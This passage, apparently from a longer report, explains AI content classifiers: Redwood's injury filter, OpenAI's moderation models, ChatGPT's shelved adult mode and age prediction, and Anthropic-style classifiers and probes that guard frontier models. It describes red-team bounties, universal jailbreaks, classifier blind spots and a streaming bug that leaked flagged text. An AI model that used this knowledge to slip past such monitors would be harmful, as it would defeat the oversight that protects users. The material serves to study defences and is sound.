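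Ziegler, who told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing", also blamed the broad definition of injury. He wished the team had trained the classifier on a broad definition and tested it against a narrower one covering only clear injuries, which would have left a safety margin between the two. Because the team used the same broad definition for both, every ambiguous sentence at its edge counted as a failure.

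The team's most general explanation was that the classifier often didn't understand the story. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which a crate will crush a character's legs unless she presses a button before a timer runs out. The next sentence mentions only that the timer ran out, so the reader has to infer the injury. A classifier that can't do this will let the sentence through, however well its developers have defined an injury.

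A stronger model should make fewer mistakes of this kind (the section on classifiers that guard frontier models covers newer ones). One reader gave GPT-3 a text that Redwood's classifier had missed, and GPT-3 recognised the death when told to go through the text step by step. The team replied that this was unsurprising, since the text had been found by searching for a different model's failures, and that the fair test is how easily people can find failures in GPT-3 itself. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to do substantially better but to leave developers in much the same position, because even the best models of 2022 failed to understand many things that people understand.

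### Paul Christiano's case for the project

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who proposed the project and sat on Redwood's board, made the case for it before the results came in. He sees two main sources of danger in advanced AI. People may be unable to judge whether a system's actions are good, and a system that behaves well in every test may still do something terrible in a situation it never encountered in training. The injury filter was practice for the second problem, and a natural remedy for that problem is to search for the dangerous situations in advance.

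He thought the comparison was good because injuries are very easy to recognise. A model should need to learn little about the world to do this, so any remaining failures would come from how developers train models, which tends to leave them unreliable in rare cases. He also thought developers could accept many false positives, since most inputs are plainly safe. He was much more ambitious about misses, and spoke of ten to thirty nines of reliability. Ten nines means at most one failure in ten billion. Redwood's system reached between four and five nines. At Redwood's labelling prices, confirming ten nines by random sampling would cost about $10 billion.

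Christiano acknowledged that the classifier would make honest mistakes, whereas the systems he worried about might wait for a chance to cause harm. He guessed that this difference made the project about half as useful, rather than a hundred times less useful.

The classifier was the first step of Redwood's plan. The second was to train the generator by reinforcement learning, with the classifier's score as the reward, until it met the same standard without a filter. The generator would then no longer need repeated sampling, and checking it would take little effort because the classifier could score its outputs. Christiano thought both steps were relevant to future systems and was unsure which would be harder.

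Redwood Research dropped the second step. It reasoned that the main gain would be speed, and that a developer could get most of that speed from ordinary training and a classifier built into the generator, as in LaMDA. It later said it no longer fully stood by these arguments. A better reason to stop was that the classifier still missed some injuries, and a generator rewarded for satisfying the classifier could have learned to write those. The same risk arises when developers train a model on text that a classifier has accepted, which a later section covers.

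The September account undermines Christiano's assumption that the task was easy. If the classifier missed injuries because it couldn't follow the story, the project was largely measuring comprehension. A bigger model would then improve the score, but the team wouldn't learn how to prevent rare failures in a model that does understand the story. The team accepted this and wanted future tasks in which only a competent system could cause the catastrophe. It moved first to simpler tasks that a computer can check, such as judging whether the brackets in a string match, which also removes the need for human labelling.

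The project gives more support to his argument for searching before deployment. The random test gave almost the same result for all four classifiers, and only the searches showed how easily people could defeat them.

### Scott Alexander and the question of control

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, drew a distinction similar to the team's. An AI can fail because it is too stupid to understand the situation, or because it understands but has learned the wrong boundary for what people want. He expects the first problem to solve itself, since an AI clever enough to be dangerous will probably understand the world, but the second might not. He concluded that Redwood had failed to build an unbeatable classifier, though he reported the team's view that a lack of capability might be the cause.

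In a later essay on Astral Codex Ten, he used the project to argue that AI companies lack control of their models. He wrote that Redwood had to find and punish 6,000 wrong responses to halve their frequency, and that another 6,000 might halve it again, but it might never reach zero.

This account needs some correction. Contractors found failures at half the rate, but the failure rate in ordinary use didn't measurably change. The 6,000 figure is roughly the number of texts from rounds one and three, and omits the 12,514 from round two. Alexander was discussing a method that trains a chatbot by rewarding and punishing its answers, whereas Redwood trained only the classifier and left the generator unchanged. If every 6,000 examples did double the search time, twelve more doublings would raise it from 26 minutes to about 1,800 hours, most of a working year, which would be considerable control.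 Redwood never tried for a second doubling, and a commenter on the original announcement suspected that the first was the easiest.

Alexander expects failures of understanding to go away, so by his own distinction the September account weakens the project as evidence. But that account doesn't explain every failure. In the worst cases, the text plainly stated that a character had died and the classifier still scored it as safe because of the surrounding text, which is hard to attribute to a subtle plot.

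A developer who relies on the filter cares less about why it misses an injury than about whether it does. Redwood's developers had a clear rule, more than 100 labellers and a whole project devoted to one kind of content. They could make injuries very rare in ordinary stories, but they could not enforce the rule against someone determined to break it. In that sense, Alexander was right that they lacked control.

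## OpenAI's content classifiers and explicit text in ChatGPT

Redwood Research spent months on a filter for one kind of content from one generator, whereas OpenAI's classifiers have to handle many kinds of content from all the products that run on its models. OpenAI took on a harder task in October 2025, when it announced that ChatGPT would write erotica for adults but not for children.

### The GPT-3 filter

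In 2021 OpenAI required most developers who built products on GPT-3 to check the model's outputs, which it called completions, with a content filter that labeled each text 0 for safe, 1 for sensitive or 2 for unsafe. A developer in the forum thread *Applying the content filter* quoted the requirement to use it "to prevent Unsafe (CF=2) completions". According to a developer's message for rejected texts in another thread, *Content-Filter JS code*, label 2 could mean profanity, prejudice or hatred, explicit material, or a harmful portrayal of some group. A thriller publisher that wanted to allow swearing but not hatred would not have been able to tell from the label which one the filter had found.

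The filter was a language model too. It read the text and generated a single token, the label, so a developer could also look up the probability of each label. OpenAI's interface reported these as log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities. A probability of 1 has a log-probability of 0, and smaller probabilities have more negative ones: 0.5 becomes −0.69 and 0.1 becomes −2.3. OpenAI told developers to accept label 2 only if its log-probability was at least −0.355. *ProdRev* (2025), which uses the filter to clean a set of customers' product reviews, writes the rule as

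reject if ln P(label 2) ≥ −0.355

Since e^(−0.355) is 0.70, the "unsafe" label (2) stood only if the filter assigned it a probability of at least about 70%. Below that, the developer's program switched to label 0 or 1, whichever was more probable. For example, if the filter assigned 60% to label 2, 30% to label 1 and 10% to label 0, the text counted as sensitive and the developer could show it, even though "unsafe" was the most probable label.

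Some harmless text still scored above the cut-off. In *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names output*, Osho reported that the filter had given label 2 to a list of animals written by GPT-3, including a bee, a duck and a llama. The label's log-probability was −0.35437, a probability of 70.16%, and the cut-off was −0.355, or 70.12%. The first person to reply got the rule backwards and told Osho that the text was "good to go" because its score was above −0.355. A developer who followed that advice would have shown readers the texts that the filter was most confident were unsafe. Another user corrected the mistake by converting the numbers to percentages.

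Other users found mistakes that look like reactions to single words. In *Other languages and unsafe completions*, Cosmin described a harmless Romanian text that was flagged and asked about "cum", which means "how" in Romanian. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) mentions a positive statement that contained the word "lesbian" and triggered a warning. OpenAI warned of false positives in its documentation, and a reply to Giada in the OpenAI forum thread *How does the content filter work?* said the filter was built "to err on the side of caution". These examples can show what kind of mistake the filter made, but not how often it made them.

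### How OpenAI built its replacement

OpenAI announced a new classifier in August 2022, in *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022). A developer sends a text to this service, the Moderation endpoint, and gets back a score for each of several categories. The accompanying paper is unusually open about how the company made it. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, began by writing definitions for five categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. They divided the first three by severity. Sexual content, for example, has four levels:

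- S3 is sexual content involving minors.
- S2 depicts sexual activities that could be illegal in real life.
- S1 is erotic content that depicts nothing illegal.
- S0 is medical or educational material, which the classifier should accept.

The classifier produces eight scores, one for each of the five main categories and one each for the most severe level of sexual content, hate and violence. A developer can therefore try to allow sexual text and block sexual text about minors. But S2 has no separate score, so the scores don't directly separate lawful erotica from a rape scene.

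Examples of harmful text were hard to collect because most traffic is harmless. Hateful threats made up 0.017% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled, so someone reading prompts at random would go through about 6,000 to find one. OpenAI used active learning, in which the current classifier helps to choose what people label next. The team scored a large random sample of real traffic, then picked some texts at random, some that scored high for a category, and some that scored close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. People labelled these texts, the team retrained the classifier, and the cycle started again.

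To test the method, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 labelled public texts and ran three rounds, each time selecting about 2,000 texts from 500,000. With random selection, 3.4% of the selected texts were unwanted, compared with about 40% with active learning. For hateful threats, the share rose from 0.03% to 0.67%, so a batch of 2,000 would contain about 13 instead of probably none. However, an unwanted text that the classifier confidently scores as harmless has neither a high score nor an uncertain one, so it can only be found through the random part of the sample, which finds such texts slowly.

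Labels from real traffic made a large difference. The team trained one classifier on about 90,000 public texts, a second with 69,000 synthetic texts added, and a third with another 60,000 from OpenAI's own traffic. They compared the three by the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision (the share of flagged texts that are really unwanted) over every level of recall (the share of unwanted texts that are flagged). A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores the share of unwanted texts in the test set. On OpenAI's traffic, the three classifiers scored 0.417, 0.551 and 0.843 for hate, and 0.063, 0.086 and 0.621 for self-harm. Facebook had seen the same effect when it added real provocations to its chatbot's safety data. Using real examples raises the privacy problem that the leak of AI Dungeon's stories exposed. Markov and colleagues write that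 OpenAI masked personal information and used data only from customers who had consented.

To find labelling mistakes, the team split the training data in half, trained a classifier on each half and used it to score the other half. Auditors then checked a random sample of the texts whose score and label disagreed. If more than 30% of the sampled labels were wrong, people relabelled all the disputed texts. The team also stopped judging labellers by how often they agreed with an auditor, because agreement, like a classifier's accuracy, is misleading when nearly every text is harmless.

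The classifier had also learned to react to certain words. An early version confidently classified the words "black women." as hateful. Another gave a high hate score to "all immigrants.", probably because 17 of the 21 training texts with that phrase were hateful. To find such words, the team deleted tokens from a flagged text one at a time while its score stayed above 0.8, then looked at what was left. This shortened the texts from 722 characters to 16 on average. About 97% of the remnants were words that did signal unwanted content. The rest included stray full stops and fragments of words spelled out with spaces.

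The team used the set of synthetic texts to counter this bias. They filled sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a group of people, which made a hateful example, or an object such as a black blanket, which made a harmless one. A classifier can learn from such pairs that hate speech requires both the insult and the group. The set produced the improvement for hate from 0.417 to 0.551, but it didn't remove the bias. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that "her" could still raise the sexual score, which matters to anyone who wants to write a love story about a woman, and that "gay" could still raise the hate score.

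### The current model and its accuracy

OpenAI released its current moderation model in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), it is based on GPT-4o, a much larger model than the one behind the 2022 classifier, and it handles images as well as text. It covers 13 categories, including new ones for advice on committing crimes. OpenAI reports a 42% improvement on its own test of 40 languages. The company's developer guide still recommended the model in November 2026.

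OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the model's accuracy by category, from tests run when the model was released. The table shows these results alongside the 2022 figures. OpenAI refers to the same public test set for both, but some definitions have changed, so small differences mean little.

| Category | 2022 classifier | Current model |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.970 | 0.950 |
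| Sexual, involving minors | 0.764 | 0.872 |
| Hate | 0.797 | 0.790 |
| Hate with threats | 0.727 | 0.711 |
| Harassment | 0.619 | 0.832 |
| Self-harm | 0.807 | 0.841 |
| Violence | 0.737 | 0.875 |
| Graphic violence | 0.606 | 0.822 |

Scores for violence and harassment improved a great deal, but the score for hate did not. Explicit sexual text is the easiest category to classify in both columns, and text that involves minors is clearly harder. These scores are averages over all thresholds, so they don't measure performance at the one threshold where OpenAI's service marks a text as flagged. OpenAI gives no miss rate or false-positive rate there, and a developer in *Understanding category_scores moderation values* complained that the service doesn't show its thresholds.

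OpenAI has changed its instructions to developers more than it has changed the scores. In 2021 it required them to block any text labelled 2. Its current guide tells them to treat scores as signals, "not as an automatic blocking decision", and warns that a model's refusal can be flagged because it discusses the harmful request. If a developer streams a reply as the model writes it, the scores arrive only after the user has read the reply, so a developer who wants to block replies must make users wait until the full text has been scored.

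Unlike the old label, separate categories let developers choose what to filter, but only from the categories OpenAI had picked. In the thread *Moderation Endpoint vs Content Filter alpha*, a developer complained that the new classifier accepted a crude insult that the old filter had rejected. No category covered ordinary profanity, so all the scores were low, and lowering a threshold wouldn't have helped. Another user replied that the service shouldn't be "a nanny for adults". OpenAI has since released gpt-oss-safeguard, which lets developers settle such disputes for themselves. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, the developer writes a policy in plain language and the classifier applies it. In principle, the same classifier could enforce one policy for adults and another for children.

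### ChatGPT's adult mode, announced and shelved

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, on the principle that the company should "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI delayed the launch from the end of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. *OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT ahead of adult content* reports that Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications, confirmed the later date. OpenAI postponed the launch again in March 2026.

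By then, the plan had narrowed. Tech Times' *OpenAI Will Launch a 'Naughty' Version of ChatGPT for Adults Despite Oppositions* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, described a mode that would allow erotic text but not erotic pictures, audio or video. An OpenAI spokesperson called the intended result "smut" and "not pornography".

On 25 March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had indefinitely shelved ChatGPT's erotic mode after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* reports that OpenAI confirmed the hold and linked it to a shift towards business products. OpenAI also said it wants to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding whether to release the mode, according to Android Authority's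 *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the mode still had no launch date and that the old restrictions applied.

Most public information about OpenAI's decision to cancel ChatGPT's adult mode comes from unnamed sources in two newspapers, and OpenAI has published no test of how well the mode would have worked. Cumhuriyet's *ChatGPT için geliştirilen yetişkin modu rafa kaldırıldı* lists technical difficulties among the causes but doesn't describe them. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence that classifiers couldn't do what the mode required.

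### What two policies would ask of one model

If OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse erotica, loosening the filter for adults won't make the model write any, as with the refusals in AI Dungeon. If OpenAI trains the model to write erotica on request, every account uses a model trained to do so, and protecting children depends on what OpenAI adds, which could be a filter, an instruction to the model about the user's age, or both. OpenAI says on its pages that it "applies additional protections" to accounts of under-18s, but doesn't specify which of these methods it uses.

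For adults, the filter would have to allow erotica but still block sexual violence and anything involving minors. Telepolis.pl's *ChatGPT dla dorosłych ze szczegółami. Część osób będzie zawiedziona* calls this much harder than moderating ordinary conversation, because the difference between permitted and harmful material is so small. The published accuracy figures probably overstate how well a classifier would do this. The score of 0.872 for text about minors comes from a test set with many kinds of text, and a recipe or a threat is easy to distinguish from a sexual story about a child. In an adult mode, nearly all the text would be sexual, and the classifier would have to work out the characters' ages, perhaps from a school uniform mentioned twenty messages earlier. OpenAI may have better classifiers inside ChatGPT than the one it gives to developers, but it hasn't published figures for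 them.

Mistakes at this boundary could also suspend users' accounts, as well as remove their text. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a penalty for people whose requests sexualise children. Kumari, in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, reports that ChatGPT removes the conversation and suspends the account for 24 hours, and that repeated violations can lead to closure and a report to the police. An adult mode would bring in many lawful sexual stories, and even a small rate of false alarms would get some of their authors suspended, much as AI Dungeon's first filter banned innocent players.

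OpenAI introduced a classifier for images of child abuse along with the new penalty, and it did report a result for the classifier. Compared with its existing system, reviewers had 48% fewer images to check and found about the same number of abusive ones, so a flagged image was nearly twice as likely to be abusive (1/0.52 is 1.9). This is useful progress, because false positives fell with no obvious rise in misses. But the result is for images, and it is relative to an older system whose error rate isn't public.

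### Deciding who is an adult

A second classifier decides which policy applies by estimating whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) describes a model that bases this estimate on the age the person gave, how old the account is, when the person is active and how they use ChatGPT. By November, the signals also included the general topics of conversation, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. If the model predicts a minor, or OpenAI isn't confident about the person's age, the account gets the stricter policy, which reduces graphic violence and sexual, romantic or violent role play, among other things.

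OpenAI concedes that age prediction "is not perfect" and publishes no error rates. The only figure comes from the Wall Street Journal. Keegan relays it in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*: the system had classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. Telepolis.pl applies that rate to as many as 100 million weekly users under 18, which would mean up to 12 million minors classified as adults. The figure comes from one point in the system's development, and the system may have improved since.

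An error of that size would matter more than most errors in the content filter. Suppose minors ask for erotica, the 12% who pass as adults get it, and the filter for everyone else misses 5% of explicit texts. Then 12% of the requests succeed because of the age model and another 4.4% because of the filter, for a total of 16.4%. Cutting the filter's misses from 5% to 1% would lower the total only to 12.9%. Identity checks for everyone who wanted the adult mode would stop most of the requests that succeed because of the age model, and Altman had promised erotica only to "verified" adults. OpenAI doesn't explain on its age prediction pages whether a prediction would have been enough to get access.

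When OpenAI is unsure whether a ChatGPT user is a minor, it applies the stricter policy. Like lowering the threshold in any filter, this reduces one kind of error and increases another, so fewer minors are treated as adults but more adults are treated as minors. After the worldwide launch, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that ChatGPT was treating some adults as teenagers, and that they resented having to give up private information to correct the mistake. Adults can prove their age by sending a selfie or an identity document to a company called Persona. OpenAI says that Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimate of age. Adults who are able and willing to do this can correct the error in a few minutes, and OpenAI then stops running age prediction on their accounts. OpenAI does not say how many adults have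 had to verify their age this way.

Sorting users correctly by age is of little use if the stricter policy doesn't work. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, for users aged 13 to 17 (The Indian Express, *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*). Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, tested it and found that some of the promised safeguards weren't working (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports failures in five key areas. ChatGPT already runs two content policies, which differ over violence and role play. Although these are one group's tests of a product two months old, they suggest that the stricter policy lets through content it should block, even while the adult policy doesn't allow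 erotica.

### Emotional dependence

The remaining objection is about harm to adults who would have been entitled to use the feature. According to Tech Times, OpenAI's advisers warned that AI-written erotica could make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and one feared that the chatbot could become a "sexy suicide coach" for a vulnerable person. Investors also had reason for caution, since OpenAI was already facing lawsuits over users' suicides.

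A classifier that scores one message at a time cannot detect emotional dependence, wherever its threshold is set, because the same affectionate message to a lonely person may be harmless at first and part of a problem after six months of nightly conversations. LaMDA's developers had met a milder form of this difficulty with faults that appear only across many replies. A system could look for dependence in someone's whole history, but it would have to read months of their most intimate conversations, and people disagree far more about where attachment becomes unhealthy than about what is explicit.

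OpenAI first responded by appointing a council of eight experts on mental health and wellbeing, in the same month that Altman announced the plan. The company kept preparing the launch despite the council's warning, which Telepolis.pl dates to January 2026. By late March, OpenAI said it needed research on attachment before launching.

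## Classifiers that guard frontier models

Since 2025, AI companies have also used filter classifiers to keep their most capable models from giving out dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a chemical weapon. The filtering method is the same, but these classifiers look for dangerous information rather than offensive text, and the answers they have to stop may be polite, factual and well written.

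*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse, and a universal jailbreak works on nearly every question in a field. The researchers mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks because building a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who couldn't check any of the answers would need detailed, correct ones about most of those steps.

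### Written rules and synthetic examples

The researchers first write a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what to block and what to allow. In an example for chemical weapons, the blocked categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the allowed ones include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues consider the allowed categories essential for limiting unnecessary refusals.

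Anthropic then generated the training examples with a version of its model trained to be helpful without refusing. This model wrote questions for every category and answered them, and another model removed any accidental refusals. The researchers varied the texts by translating and paraphrasing them, had a model imitate known jailbreaks, and added harmless texts from contractors.

OpenAI had searched its real traffic for rare harmful texts, using only data from customers who had consented. Anthropic's method avoids the search and the privacy problem, and the company can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new examples. But invented examples may not resemble what people write. OpenAI's classifiers had improved far more from real traffic than from synthetic texts, and Anthropic's researchers later suggested that training data closer to real traffic might help.

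Finally, Anthropic fine-tunes two Claude models on the examples. The input classifier checks the user's prompt, and the output classifier checks the reply.

### Stopping a reply midway

When a developer streams a reply, OpenAI's moderation service returns its scores only after the user has read the text. Anthropic's output classifier updates its score after every token, and the system cuts off the reply as soon as the score passes the threshold.

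Judging a reply from its opening makes training harder, because each training text has only one label for the whole text. Sharma and colleagues trained the classifier to predict that label after every token and added up the penalties for all positions. Since the system can't take back a decision to stop, whether it stops a reply depends on the highest score so far. Over the first three quarters of training, they therefore gradually shifted the penalty from each token's own score to the highest score up to that point.

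Scoring every token also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a classifier had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm at each token, it would wrongly stop about 0.1% of harmless replies with 1,000 tokens and about 1% of those with 10,000.

### What the first version blocked

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 to anyone who could get Claude to answer ten questions about such weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a product.

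One report had looked like a complete success until Anthropic found that its own software had a fault and kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply. Filtering therefore also depends on software that stops a reply promptly once the classifier flags it.

The researchers then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, with more allowed categories and new thresholds. With these classifiers, Claude refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that used methods absent from the training data, compared with 14% without them. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computation of running the model. The researchers tested this version only with automated attempts, without people who could adapt their attempts to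 it.

Sharma and colleagues also compared the classifiers with safety training by replaying a sample of the attackers' prompts to different versions of the system. A Claude model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and training it to avoid harm lowered that only to about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The classifiers therefore accounted for most of the reduction on these prompts, but safety training may do better with ordinary users, since the prompts came from people trying to defeat safeguards.

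A single miss matters less here than in Redwood Research's injury task, where one bad sentence counted as a failure. The most successful attacker got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. At a 60% chance of a detailed answer per step, the chance of getting all ten steps of a process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues offer a similar model as an illustration. Both assume that the steps are independent and equally hard, and the 0.6% figure also leaves out partial answers and repeated attempts.

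### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's next system came a year later. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made three main changes.

The first was to judge replies in context. "Heat it gently until it thickens" is fine in a custard recipe but may be harmful in reply to a different prompt. The older output classifier read only the reply, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and reply together. It cost about 50% more to run, but attackers found serious weaknesses less than half as often. A weakness counted as serious if a single jailbreak got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

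The second change was to use two stages. A classifier that needs little compute checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more compute, which makes the final classification. The first stage can have many false positives, because each one only leads to a second check.

The third change made the first stage almost free. Like PPLM, the new first stage reads the language model's internal state, whose numbers researchers call activations. Anthropic uses a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

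probability of harm = σ(w · activations + b)

Here w is the weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The guarded model already computes the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. For a Google model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

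A simple probe would raise too many false alarms, so Cunningham and colleagues average its scores over 16 tokens during training to keep one odd token from stopping a reply. They also weight each token's training penalty by the exponential of its score. If two replies open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions, an ordinary penalty pushes the probe's estimate towards 50% throughout that paragraph, because half the texts with that opening are labelled harmful. With the researchers' settings, a token that the probe rates 95% likely to be harmful gets about 400 times the weight of one it rates at 5%. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, but it is penalized heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless text.

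In the final system, a probe checks every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then takes a weighted average of their scores, with 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function σ. If the probe's score is 2, which alone would give a probability of 88%, and the classifier's is −4, the combined score is −0.7, which gives about 33%. Combining the scores works well because the two tend to make different mistakes.

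| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The new system's large improvement was in cost. The 3.5 is a percentage of the older classifiers' cost, so if those added about 24% to the cost of running Claude, as in 2025, the new system would add roughly 0.8%. Anthropic compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the 0.073% in the table is the fairer comparison. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

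A refusal rate of one in 2,000 can still be a nuisance for some people. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If chemists and biologists sent 1% of all requests and received all the refusals, the system would refuse 5% of their requests.

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious weakness. Finding it took 30 hours, compared with 26 minutes to find a failure in Redwood's last classifier, which had a different task. One weakness is too few to show that the probe made the system safer, since the two-stage system's rate would predict about 1.7 in 198,000 attempts. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though they needed automated tools and much effort.

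### A verdict at every token

Anthropic doesn't release its classifiers, but *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes one from Astroware AI that anyone can download. It has 0.8 billion parameters. After each token of a reply, it estimates the probability that the text so far is unsafe. It flags the reply if one estimate reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70. For example, if the estimates were 0.10, 0.75, 0.30, 0.72 and 0.81, it would flag the reply at the fifth token. The application can then stop the reply, replace the rest or send it for review.

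HaloGuard's training differs from that of Anthropic's classifiers in how it treats the harmless opening of a harmful reply. Its training labels mark where the harm begins in each text. If a reply restates the question, adds a caveat and then gives a dangerous procedure, the tokens before the procedure are labeled safe and the rest unsafe.

The first version still learned to rely on the user's question instead of the reply. It could score well that way because about 98% of the harmful replies in its training data were harmful from the first token. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with 332 pairs of replies, each pair answering the same prompt, with one reply safe throughout and the other turning harmful partway. The classifier flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of the pairs, both replies in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe reply, though a classifier that judged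 the replies should sometimes make that mistake. An output filter with this fault would add little to an input filter, and it would block a careful answer to an alarming question.

Relabelling about 19,000 borderline replies as safe halved the false positives but made the classifier miss far more harmful text. The researchers got better results from 106,043 new replies in which every safe reply had a harmful counterpart for the same prompt. They fine-tuned a copy of the classifier on these replies, then averaged the copy's parameters with the original's.

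On 12,347 replies from six public test sets, the share of safe replies that HaloGuard flagged fell from 23.0% to 14.3%, and the share of harmful replies it missed fell from 30.2% to 19.5%. On one test set it still missed 30.1% of harmful replies. The test sets contain many hard cases, such as harmless answers to questions that sound dangerous, so these rates are not directly comparable to a refusal rate of 0.05%. The researchers also attributed about a fifth of an intermediate version's apparent errors to wrong labels in the tests. But they designed the corrections partly around mistakes on these tests, so the classifier may do worse on new text.

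*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes the company's matching input classifier and reports a 4.3% false positive rate and a 9.5% miss rate on prompts. On the three test sets that label both prompts and replies, replies were harder to judge.

HaloGuard also shows how much these filters differ from those in chatbots and games. Lenin and colleagues count a rude reply as safe if it doesn't help anyone do harm, so the classifier would let through many replies that Facebook's safety layer was built to catch. It still makes familiar errors, with false positives that included "coke" for the drink and "kill the lights".

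Even when a classifier scores every token, some harmful text still reaches the user, who has already seen the start of the harmful passage by the time it is flagged. When even a small leak would be serious, Lenin and colleagues recommend holding back a short stretch of text before showing it.

### What makes a probe more accurate

A probe works only on the model whose activations it learned from, so a developer must train a new one for each model. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) studied how a probe's accuracy depends on the size of the model and the number of labelled examples. They trained probes on 20 open models, using 32 to one million examples. Their measure of error is the chance that a randomly chosen harmless text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmful one, so guessing gives 0.5.

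With enough labels, the error falls to a floor that depends on the model's size. For one family of models, Qwen2.5, and the task of recognising false statements, the floor is

floor = 0.15 · N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the model's size multiplies the floor by 0.86. With D labelled examples, the error is

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) · 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)

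A model with 7 billion parameters and 10,000 labels has a predicted error of 0.14. Doubling the model's size would reduce the error to 0.12, and collecting ten times as many labels would reduce it to 0.10. Larger models also need fewer labels, because the formulas multiply the number of labels by the square root of the parameter count. Probes that detect harmful requests and jailbreaks followed the same formulas with different constants.

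This is encouraging because models with more dangerous knowledge should also be easier to monitor from the inside. But the error of 0.10 is an average over all thresholds, so it doesn't mean that a probe misses 10% of harmful texts. A commercial filter uses a strict threshold that rarely flags harmless traffic. The study also tested no model larger than 72 billion parameters and no prompts adapted to evade the probes.

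Probes also allow finer settings than LaMDA's single safety score did. *PGuard* (2026) presents a similar guard from Alibaba that lets deployers set a separate threshold for each category of risk and choose whether a flag triggers a report, an interruption or a redirection. The guard leaves the guarded model unchanged and adds 0.82% to 2.26% to the running time of a 122-billion-parameter model.

### One model with two sets of filters

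Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two products with identical parameters but different filters. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners without some of the safeguards. Fable 5, which is for general use, has extra classifiers that look for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another on its outputs, and work on building frontier AI models.

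When one of these classifiers flags a request, the system passes it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on deeplearning.ai, reports that the user sees a message about the switch and that Fable 5 can refuse such requests instead. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 scores about the same as Mythos 5 where the classifiers don't trigger and about the same as Opus 4.8 where they do.

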